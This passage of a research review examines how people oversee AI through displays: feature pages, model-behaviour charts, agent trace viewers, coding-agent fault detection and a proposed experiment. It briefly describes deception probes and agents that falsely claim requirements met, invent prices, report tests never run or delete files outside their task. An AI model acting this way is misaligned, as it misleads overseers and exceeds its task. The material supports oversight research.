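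2. **Ask readers to commit themselves.** After studying the page, each reader writes one sentence saying what activates the feature. If one writes "deleting files" and another "talking about backups", the page has a problem before the test has even begun.

3. **Choose several kinds of test text.**

| Kind of text | How to find it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out top examples | The strongest activations in the unused half | Whether readers understood the examples |
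| Typical activations | A random sample of all texts that activate the feature | Whether their idea holds at ordinary strengths |
| Near misses | Change one thing at a time: "I restored the backup", "She deleted the backup", "I deleted the draft" | Which property matters |
| Similar new texts | New wordings with the same meaning, such as "The backup is gone because I removed it" | Whether readers expect activations that don't happen |
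| Unrelated texts | A random sample of the rest | How often readers predict an activation for no good reason |

4. **Take the answers from the model.** Run every text through it and record whether the feature activates, using a threshold fixed in advance. If "I restored the backup" activates the feature, then "yes" is the right answer, even if the team wrote that sentence as a near miss.

5. **Ask for a prediction and a confidence rating.** Don't tell readers whether they were right until the end, because otherwise they will learn about the feature from the test instead of the page. Give the same questions to a second group that has only a one-line label for the feature. If this group does equally well, the examples aren't adding anything. Units and features vary a great deal, so it is better to test a few dozen features with several texts of each kind than one feature with hundreds.

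6. **Report each kind of text separately.** Suppose that readers are right about 95 per cent of the held-out top examples, 60 per cent of the typical activations and 30 per cent of the similar new texts. The average of about 62 per cent would hide the fact that these results call for different repairs. To help with typical activations, the page can show examples from several strengths and let readers open the full text. The mistakes on similar new texts come from the feature, so a better layout won't prevent them. The page should state what share of such texts activates the feature, and nobody should take a missing activation as evidence that an agent deleted nothing.

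## Judging a model from charts of its behaviour

People who approve, buy or supervise a model usually look at its behaviour rather than at individual features inside it. Charts of behaviour show how often the model is wrong and about whom, how much confidence it assigns to each answer, and how much each input counted towards a decision. The experiments below all used small models that classify or score rows of a table, each describing, for example, a loan applicant or a patient. None used a page that summarises a language model's answers to many prompts, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately people read such pages.

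### Errors by class

A confusion matrix counts a model's predictions against what really happened. In this invented example, a lender checked a model on 1,000 old loans.

| | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid (900) | 810 | 90 |
| Defaulted (100) | 40 | 60 |

The model is right about 870 loans, or 87 per cent, which is worse than the 90 per cent it would get by predicting that everyone will repay. It catches 60 of the 100 defaults, so its hit rate for defaults, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is 60 per cent. Someone deciding whether the model catches enough defaults needs this figure. Of the 150 defaults it predicts, 60 are right, so its precision is 40 per cent, which is the figure a loan officer needs after receiving a predicted default.

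*Why not both?* (2025) tested how people use recall figures. Its 112 participants (the abstract gives 120) guessed whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the prediction, a second also saw the model's confidence, a third saw both of these and the model's recall for each class, and a fourth saw all of this plus charts of how much each input contributed.

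The model's recall was 91 per cent for the lower income and relatively poor for the higher one. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, those shown its recall switched to its answer 89 per cent of the time if it predicted the lower income, but only 41 per cent of the time if it predicted the higher. Participants who saw the model's confidence but not its recall switched 60 and 57 per cent of the time, respectively.

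This looks like sensible caution, but it was probably a mistake. Half of the people in the trials earned more than $100,000, and the model was right about 75 per cent of the time. If its recall for the lower income was 91 per cent there too, its recall for the higher income must have been about 59, since the two average 75. With 100 people of each kind, that gives

predictions of the higher income: 59 right, 9 wrong (87 per cent right)
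predictions of the lower income: 91 right, 41 wrong (69 per cent right)

On these figures, participants followed the model most readily where it was less reliable, because they mistook recall for precision. *Why not both?*, however, describes the 91 per cent as the model's success rate when predicting the lower income, which would be precision. It doesn't report recall for the trials, so the calculation is only an estimate. One result supports the estimate. When people in the fourth group switched to a prediction of the higher income, they were right 80 per cent of the time.

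A designer can avoid the problem by printing the counts, or by stating the share that answers the reader's question, such as "When this model predicts a default, it is right 4 times in 10." Similarly, a dashboard for a language model might report that it refused 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a test, but readers can't tell from that figure how many of its refusals were justified.

The experiment did not test a full confusion matrix. For the similar table on SAEfarer's feature page, only usability ratings and users' comments exist.

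### One loan decision as a contribution chart

A contribution chart starts from a model's average score and shows how far each input moved the score up or down for one case. SHAP, a common method for computing the contributions, makes them add up exactly:

score = average score + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a model that uses only sex and working hours, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. One applicant is a woman who works 50 hours a week. SHAP compares the model's average score with and without each fact about her, using other applicants' values in place of any fact it leaves out.

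| Facts used | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Her hours | 0.52 |
| Her sex | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.36 |

An input's contribution is the change in score when the calculation adds that input, averaged over every order in which it could add them:

sex: ½ × [(0.34 − 0.40) + (0.36 − 0.52)] = −0.11
hours: ½ × [(0.52 − 0.40) + (0.36 − 0.34)] = +0.07

The chart therefore starts at 0.40, with a bar of 0.07 to the right for hours and a bar of 0.11 to the left for sex. It ends at 0.36, and the lender declines the loan.

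The 0.52 in the table is an average over women and men who work 50 hours. If half of the applicants are men, whatever their hours, then a man who works 50 hours must score 0.68 and gets the loan, because the woman's 0.36 and his 0.68 average 0.52. A reader who removes the bar for sex gets 0.47 instead, and may wrongly conclude that the lender would have turned her down even if she were a man.

| Conclusion | Does the chart support it? |
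|---|---|
| The model scored her below the lender's threshold | Yes |
| The model uses sex, and this lowered her score | Yes |
| The lender would also have declined a man with the same hours | No. Someone has to run the model on such a man |
| Sex matters more than hours to this model in general | No. The chart covers one applicant |
| The lender declines women more often than men | No. This needs the approval rates for both |
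| She would not have repaid the loan | No. The chart shows only what the model predicted |

### Conclusions that go beyond the chart

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how often people draw unsupported conclusions of this kind. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, looked at models that predict whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each person saw four types of explanation:

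- bars showing how important each measurement is to the model overall
- a decision surface, which maps how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary
- a counterfactual, a sentence saying which changes would have produced a low-risk prediction
- the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the importance bars came with the statement that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The bars show how much a measurement affects the prediction but not whether it raises or lowers it, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

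| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right that it left the question open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance bars | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression. Guessing among three answers would be right 33 per cent of the time, so people did worse than guessing on the open question with most of these explanations. They usually inferred an answer that the display didn't support.

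Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading. The counterfactual fits this pattern, since people found it hard to understand but over-interpreted it least. The model itself fits less well, because it was just as hard to understand, yet people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the bars or the decision surface. Part of the pattern also comes from the scoring. "Cannot infer" was always wrong for the first kind of statement and always right for the second, so anyone reluctant to choose it would do better on the first and worse on the second. Each explanation had only one statement of each kind, so the wording of a single sentence could have affected the results considerably.

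The results on confidence are more worrying for oversight. People's confidence averaged 72 out of 100 for statements that the explanation settled and 67 for those it left open. With all four explanations, people who were right about settled statements were more confident than people who were wrong. For open statements, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who recognised that there was none, though the difference was significant only for the importance bars and the model itself. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to catch this mistake. A test of what the chart shows would not identify the people who make it either, because those who did well on settled statements did not do significantly better on open ones.

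### Understanding a biased model and trusting it less

People who understand a chart may change their opinion of the model behind it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* with 818 people recruited online, of whom 22 counted as experts. Their model recommended or refused loans using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was strongly biased, approving 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women on test data.

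In the first part of the research, 438 people each saw one of six displays, taken from five tools. Every display explained the same seven scenarios. Three were about men, three were about women, and the seventh compared a man and a woman who were identical except for their gender, only one of whom got the loan.

After each scenario, Kaufman and colleagues tested participants' comprehension by asking whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed towards yes or no. They measured perceived bias with questions that included whether the model was fair and whether it included potentially discriminating factors. To measure trust, they had participants rate how far they trusted the model to decide on loans for themselves and for others, and asked whether it was accurate. The table gives average totals, which are useful only for comparing the displays.

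| Display | What it looks like | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars for each input, with the probability of each outcome | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Arrows stacked from the average score to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | One bar, with inputs pushing from both sides | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | Coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
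| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A chart per input, showing the prediction as that input changes | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | A rule that nearly always gives this outcome, with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The type of display significantly affected all three scores. Comprehension was much higher when the display gave the size and direction of each contribution than when readers had to infer them. This is partly because the questions suit contribution charts. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles were not meant to show which input matters most.

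People who understood more trusted the model less (r = −0.28). A mediation analysis, which splits a relationship into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable, attributed this to perceived bias. One more point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and one more point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The indirect effect is therefore

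0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

The direct effect was only 0.05 and not significant. But the study did not randomise how biased people thought the model was, and a generally suspicious person would both call the model unfair and distrust it. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which they changed the display or the model. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
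|---|---|---|---|
| Add printed values to the ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one, in the same kind of display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a busier display instead of a simpler one, for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first experiment supports the claim that a clearer chart makes people see more bias and trust the model less, but its control group came from the earlier survey, so people were not randomly assigned to the two versions. In the last row, the busier version added a ceteris-paribus profile that appeared when readers pointed at an input, while the simpler one left out the axes. People understood the two almost equally well, but they saw less bias with the busier one and trusted the model more, even though the model's behaviour was the same.

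The smaller effects are less certain than the reported p-values suggest. With about 75 readers per version, an effect of 0.22 would normally give a p-value near 0.2, but the reported value is below 0.001, probably because the analysis treated each reader's answers to the seven scenarios as independent. The effects of 0.68 and 0.44 are large enough to be credible even if it did.

It is also unclear whether perceived bias changed people's trust. A busier display might look more thorough. The fairer model also made different decisions, and people's agreement with a decision affected their trust much more than any change of display did. In the first part of the research, trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants expected the model to give them a loan, or expected a refusal and thought it was right.

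Lower trust was the right response to a model that approved men about 17 times as often as women. But a display that lowered trust in every model would be useless for oversight, so the better measure is how much more people trust a sound model than a faulty one. In the second experiment that difference was 0.44 standard deviations, and the difference in perceived bias was 0.33. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen reader of the biased model's charts would give a higher bias rating than a randomly chosen reader of the fairer model's charts only about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the ratings did not differ. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

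The trust score also combines judgements that should be kept separate. One item was "This model is accurate", and the biased model was slightly more accurate than the fairer one (81.4 against 79.0 per cent). Someone who disagreed with that statement because they had noticed the bias was right to be worried but had no evidence about the model's accuracy.

### Showing how sure the model is

A chart of uncertainty should make people rely on a model more when it is likely to be right and less when it isn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested two designs in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*. Participants forecast how graduate-school applicants would rank, from 0 to 100, and could adopt a simple statistical model's forecast or enter their own. Some of the model's forecasts came with a violin plot, which is widest at the most likely values. Others came with a row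 of question marks, with more of them coloured gold when uncertainty was higher.

Fifty people took part in the first study, and 27 others repeated it with different applicants. The table shows how often they adopted the model's forecast.

| | Forecast alone | Violin plot | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fairly sure, first study | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Model fairly sure, second study | 56% | 69% | 70% |
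| Model unsure, first study | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| Model unsure, second study | 38% | 44% | 30% |

Question marks produced the largest gap between the two situations, 22 points in the first study and 40 in the second. With the forecast alone, the gaps were 1 and 18 points. In both studies, showing uncertainty led people to adopt significantly more of the forecasts with low uncertainty, but it did not significantly change what they did when uncertainty was high, which is when an overseer most needs people to hesitate.

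Neither display made the final forecasts significantly more accurate. The average error changed by about 1.5 to 2 points on the 100-point scale, and in one comparison it increased. People still felt more confident with the uncertainty displays, with about three times the odds of giving a higher confidence rating. They also rated the violin plot higher for trust, although the question marks seemed better at matching people's reliance to the model's uncertainty.

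These results describe people who could already read the displays. The entry quiz asked people to tell high uncertainty from low, and 56 of the 162 who started it failed. Each participant judged only six different applicants, so the findings may depend on those few cases.

*Why not both?* is slightly more favourable to plain confidence figures. The three groups that saw them ended up significantly more accurate than the model's 75 per cent, while the group that saw only the prediction did not. However, two of those three groups had already done better before they saw any advice, and the prediction-only group improved most on its first guesses. In three of the four groups, including the prediction-only group, accuracy rose significantly when the person was unsure and the model was sure.

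### Laying out a model's rules

Some models consist of rules, and software can also produce rules that approximate a more complicated model. Three invented loan rules might read: "If debt is high and hours are low, decline. If age is low and debt is high, decline. If hours are high, approve." An aligned layout gives each input its own column:

| Age | Debt | Hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| | High | Low | Decline |
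| Low | High | | Decline |
| | | High | Approve |

Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, used 18 rules about a made-up disease to compare ordinary text with aligned columns. They analysed the answers of 303 people in four groups. One group read the rules as text, and the other three saw them in aligned columns, with the conditions shown as words, small graphics or both. In the first task, people found the rules that matched a patient and said which outcome was most common among them. In the second, they started from an outcome and looked for the values that usually led to it.

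| Aligned layout, compared with text | First task: time | First task: accuracy | Second task: time | Second task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | −18.4 s | +3 points | −7.4 s | 0 |
| Graphics | −19.4 s | +2 points | −11.5 s | −2 points |
| Both | −18.6 s | +2 points | −9.9 s | +1 point |

Each question took roughly 40 seconds with ordinary text, and alignment nearly halved that time in the first task. Graphics saved about another 4 seconds in the second task. Accuracy barely changed, and in the first task it was close to 100 per cent with every layout, so there was little room for improvement. The faster display is therefore clearly better here. The aligned layout's main drawback is that it takes up more space.

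In a pilot with real diabetes rules, Yuan and colleagues found that participants could often guess the answer from what they already knew, so the researchers renamed age, BMI and the other inputs after minerals such as calcium and zinc. Any test of a behaviour chart has the same problem if its right answers agree with common sense. The study measured how well participants looked things up in the rules, and Yuan and colleagues say it did not test whether participants understood the model better.

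### Better decisions without understanding

People can make better decisions simply by copying an AI's answers. In the experiment on the fat content of meals, people would have done as well by accepting every answer as they did with the explanations. Following the model only when its reported confidence is high may improve decisions more, and people can do this without understanding why the model gives its answers.

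*Why not both?* measured the two things separately. After the income task, participants answered nine questions about the model, including which inputs mattered, which changes would alter a prediction, what the model would predict for a new person, and whether a given prediction was correct. People who had seen confidence figures did no better than people who had seen only predictions. Those who had also seen contribution charts did better on most of the questions. In this group, 64 per cent correctly identified the input that had counted most for a particular person, while nobody in the other three groups did.

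Yet the contribution charts did not lead to better decisions about income, and the groups did not differ significantly in spotting wrong predictions. Each person answered only two questions on spotting wrong predictions, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit there. The gain in understanding may also be somewhat overstated, because only the chart group had to pass a quiz on reading the charts before taking part. Even so, scoring well on understanding evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions.

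To test whether people use a chart, an experimenter can show some of them the model's prediction for each case with a chart from a different case. If they decide as well as people who see the matching charts, the matching charts weren't helping. The test should also include many cases where the model is wrong and the chart contains a clue to the mistake, because in those cases people can do better by reading the chart than by copying the model's prediction.

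### Choosing a chart for the task

Reviewers looking for a fault such as bias should start with outcomes and errors counted separately for each group. No single contribution chart could have shown that the loan model approved 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women. When a gap appears, reviewers should run the model on pairs of cases that differ in only one input, as in the seventh scenario of Kaufman and colleagues. Contribution charts can suggest which input to change. These charts should print their values, leave out unnecessary panels, and carry a caption on what they don't show, for example "These bars do not show what would happen if you changed an input." The captions are an untested precaution. Reviewers should also see some sound models, to check whether they flag every model that lists sex as an input.

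A good way to compare two models is to run them on the same cases and put their confusion matrices side by side, with counts for everyone and for each group. The biased loan model was 2.4 points more accurate overall, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured it. It also helps to list the cases on which the two models disagree, because those are the cases the choice will affect. Contribution charts are less suitable, since each starts from its own model's average score and the same bar can lead to different decisions. If both models are sets of rules, showing the rules in aligned columns will save time. Participants in the loan experiments saw only one model each, so those results don't show how well people compare two.

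Someone deciding whether to rely on a single output should first write down their own answer and how sure they are, since advice helped most when the person was unsure and the model was confident. They then need to see the prediction, a simple sign of its uncertainty, and the model's precision on predictions of that kind. A contribution chart is worth adding if they have to explain the decision or let somebody contest it. The sign of uncertainty needs checking against past cases before anyone relies on it. If the model was right on 70 per cent of the outputs it marked as 90 per cent certain, the display should show 70 per cent.

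## Spotting errors in the work of AI agents

An agent may take dozens of steps before it answers, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. People use displays of agents' work both to look up what an agent did and to notice errors they weren't told to expect. A display that speeds up lookups may not help people notice errors, so it matters which of the two an experiment tested.

### What an agent's record contains

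An agent's record usually lists its plan, its actions, the reasons it gave for them and the results its tools returned. If the agent uses a web browser, the record may also include screenshots. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a run in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, quite possibly longer than looking up the answer.

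An agent's record of its work can contain an error even when nearly all of it is sound. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average and then averaged those. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck its answer fell within the range counted as correct. The researchers found the mistake only by checking the agent's steps. Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because their reliability makes people complacent.

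### Looking up facts in the record

AgentGUI is a program for watching and directing several agents at once. It shows them as workers in an office, and opening a desk shows that agent's action feed, timeline, files and commands. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared the program with the Hermes Dashboard, the viewer that comes with the agent they used.

Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and as many about a different run in the dashboard. In one run the agent had trained an image classifier, and in the other it had improved a prompt for answering medical questions. The questions covered, for example, how the agent had divided its time and which files it had produced. Both programs offered the same categories of information, and half of the participants used AgentGUI first.

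People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They also got more answers right with AgentGUI, 93 per cent against 80 (p = 0.031). The gap in accuracy is partly due to one person who scored only 50 per cent with the dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84 per cent with it.

The p-values show how often a difference at least as large as the real one would appear if the labels "AgentGUI" and "dashboard" were swapped at random for each person. With eight people there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of swaps, and a p-value of 0.023 means that 6 of them give such a difference in time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, but the eight people were fairly similar, and others might benefit more or less.

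The questions also came with hints about where to look. The experiment is good evidence that AgentGUI makes lookups faster, but it did not test whether people notice when the agent has made a mistake.

### Judging a finished answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

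In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and checked the results with the existing display, which lists the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The person and the agent together got the task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 at working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

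In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed that. The display included these facts, but people found it long and repetitive. In the failed pizza order, the text wrongly listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two.

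The second study tried out three shorter displays. Participants judged whether completed answers were correct, and could still open the full record.

| Display | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

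Participants did best with the checklist but also took longest with it. Each display had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The participants' explanations are more informative than this comparison. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website but not that it misread the page.

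For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

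| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 per cent with the old display to 77.1 per cent with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. Both were correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. People did not recognise any more of the wrong answers with the new display. They recognised them about 40 seconds faster, but the confidence interval for that effect includes zero.

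The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a correct one, so a colleague could have used their doubts to decide what to check again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

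The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met still got a green tick. A program that compiled such checklists could add its own mistakes. But participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

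The task in this study was closer to oversight than to a lookup, because nobody told people where the mistake was. But the question "Is this result correct?" prompted them to look for a mistake, which they found half the time.

### Noticing a fault that nobody has announced

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice faults while they are trying to get work done. Thirty-six people who knew some Python used a coding agent to write six short functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to run automatic checks before handing in a function, and were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

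The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a visible fault, where the checks failed and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it had a silent fault, which the checks didn't catch. For example, one function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty version ignored the refunds. A person could find this fault by testing a charge together with an equal refund, which should total zero.

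People fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39 per cent. They had rarely been idle. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but what they did often couldn't have exposed the fault:

| Stage reached | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
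| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from reading the code or from a general check. The largest losses came from people who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work. In five cases the evidence of the fault was on the screen, but the person didn't recognise it.

People's confidence ratings barely indicated whether they had missed a fault or failed to fix it. In 34 of the 43 cases (79 per cent) where they missed or failed to fix a silent fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for faults they fixed and 3.49 for the rest.

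Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses, but Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that gaze is not a reliable marker of good oversight. People's eyes settled on a new spot less often when they fixed the fault (147 times a minute, against 167 when they didn't), but this compares different people. Among the 16 participants who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, the pattern reversed, with about seven more fixations a minute in the successful task. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish successes from failures either.

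People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 on the others, and they also spent a larger share of that time without typing. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the longer sessions are partly a result of finding the fault. The difference is therefore not evidence that making people wait would help them find more faults.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result needs repeating. Success rates varied from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so a different set of faults could have given a very different average.

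Of these experiments, only this one tested whether people notice unannounced faults. Its participants had much more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is right 99 times in 100. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, and after the third task people saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of unannounced faults they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

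### Watching agents instead of reading about them

One proposal for overseeing AI systems quickly is to have people look at visual displays instead of reading long records. It separates checks that take days or weeks from those that take seconds or minutes. A weaker but trusted AI could probably replace the person in most quick checks. The proposal makes exceptions for rare, high-stakes decisions that justify a person's time, and for fields in which the weaker AI isn't robust enough. Reading text is too slow in these cases, whereas people can see many things at once and are good at spotting anomalies by eye.

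The proposal suggests several displays:

- An agent adds symbols to its output to show what it is doing, such as a magnifying glass for searching or a warning sign for uncertainty.
- Software colours each word or part of a word by the output of a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and estimates, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. Hue and saturation could show two probes at once.
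- Another model turns activations into pictures, so that a dog appears when the model is processing the idea of a dog. A continuous stream of activations becomes a video.
- Hundreds of agents appear as a swarm of moving particles, coloured by what they are doing, with lines for their interactions.

A person watching such a display would look for dangerous patterns and stop the agent if necessary. The proposal includes no experiment with readers, and none of the studies in this section tested these displays on people overseeing AI. AgentGUI's office is the most similar to the swarm, but its experiment had people look up facts in single runs.

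A plot from the fruit-fly laboratory is a good example of what the proposal is meant to achieve. A researcher there checked an agent's analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so if the two lines don't, he can see immediately that something has gone wrong. In a counterexample from the same laboratory, shifting the agent's labels by a single video frame would attach every label to the wrong moment, but the plot would still look plausible. The plot works for the faults it was designed to reveal, provided the reader knows what normal looks like.

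Each display can also be wrong before anyone reads it. An agent that writes "three items added" when there are two can just as easily choose the wrong symbol. A probe that wrongly fires on 1 per cent of words would colour about 50 words in a 5,000-word record with no errors. Readers would have to learn to ignore these false alarms, and might then ignore the words that matter. Word length could also distort how readers interpret the colours, since it affected how important people thought words were in the saliency experiments.

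### Rare targets and wandering attention

Psychologists have tested how well people find rare things in pictures, mostly using letters, shapes, medical images and luggage scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where about half of the pictures contained a target and searches where few did, most often 2 to 5 per cent. Earlier studies had found that rarity alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent.

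When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other things (d′) did not become significantly worse. The average shift in their cut-off for reporting a target was large, at 1.8 standard deviations across the studies, but the true figure may be lower because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was greater when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. From most of that feedback, they learn that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of saying so. Movement might change the pattern. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment with moving road scenes in which people became more reluctant to report rare hazards only if they received feedback.

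Training doesn't solve the problem, since radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, according to research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to solve it, including having people search in pairs and making searchers answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. A display that covers several kinds of fault has an additional difficulty. In an experiment reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looking for several targets at once missed more of the rarer ones.

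A simpler reason people miss rare targets may be that their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the pictures for some participants and in 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In the results from 60 people, those for whom the T was rare missed a larger share of the Ts, as is usual, and mind wandering accounted for most of this effect in most of the analyses. However, the experimenters couldn't control whose mind wandered, so something else may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

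The two explanations suggest different remedies. If overseers demand too much evidence, it may help to tell them the consequences of a missed fault. If they have stopped paying attention, shorter sessions are more promising.

People in these searches knew exactly what they were looking for, whereas a fault in an agent's work can take many forms. A designer could make one known fault easy to see by giving it a bright colour, but software that can colour the fault can also sound an alarm without a person watching. Human eyesight is most useful for finding patterns that nobody has specified in advance, and these experiments offer little reassurance that people would spot them. It is also doubtful that people can take in a whole display of detailed glyphs at once, since performance fell as the number of glyphs rose in every study that varied it.

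### Displays of robot swarms

Displays for robot swarms can also either show every individual or summarise the group. *Human collective visualization transparency* (2020) compared the two types with operators who helped four swarms of 200 members each choose the best of several options. The operators and swarms performed better with the summary, and people of differing abilities performed more alike. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) suggests that the crowd of moving individuals may have made it harder for operators to identify objects in their peripheral vision.

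This is evidence against drawing hundreds of agents as moving particles, but it doesn't show that a summary is better for finding faults. The operators were guiding a group decision, in which individual agents hardly matter. One faulty agent among 200 would barely change a summary of the group. According to *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (2020), operators using the summary had problems even in the original task. They couldn't see what individual agents were doing or whether a request had taken effect, which may have led them to repeat requests.

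### A direct comparison of text, dashboard and glyph map

None of these experiments showed people the same agent runs in all three formats (text, dashboard and glyph map). The following design would.

The experimenters collect 196 fault-free runs of an agent on short office tasks, each with a record of about 500 words, and specialists check every run. The experimenters then produce 40 faulty runs by making the agent itself go wrong. It might delete a file outside its task, invent a price, or report a test that it never ran. Software draws all the displays from the runs. The people who design the displays must not know which faults to expect, or they will add a measurement for each one. An invented price may leave a glyph unchanged, but a reader who judges that run fault-free has still missed a fault.

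One group sees the full text. Another sees a dashboard with counts of actions and errors and a one-line summary of each run. A third sees a map that shows each run as a glyph with five measurements. A fourth group should see the same five measurements in a plain table, because the text contains much more information than the glyphs. If people do as well with the table as with the map, the map's symbols and positions add nothing.

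Each group has 80 people, and each person uses only one display. Each person reviews 200 runs in four batches of 50, with ten minutes per batch, and flags the runs they think someone should investigate. Four of the runs are faulty. The number per batch varies from none to two, so that people can't stop as soon as they find one. There are 40 faults in total. Different people see different ones, and eight people in each group judge each fault.

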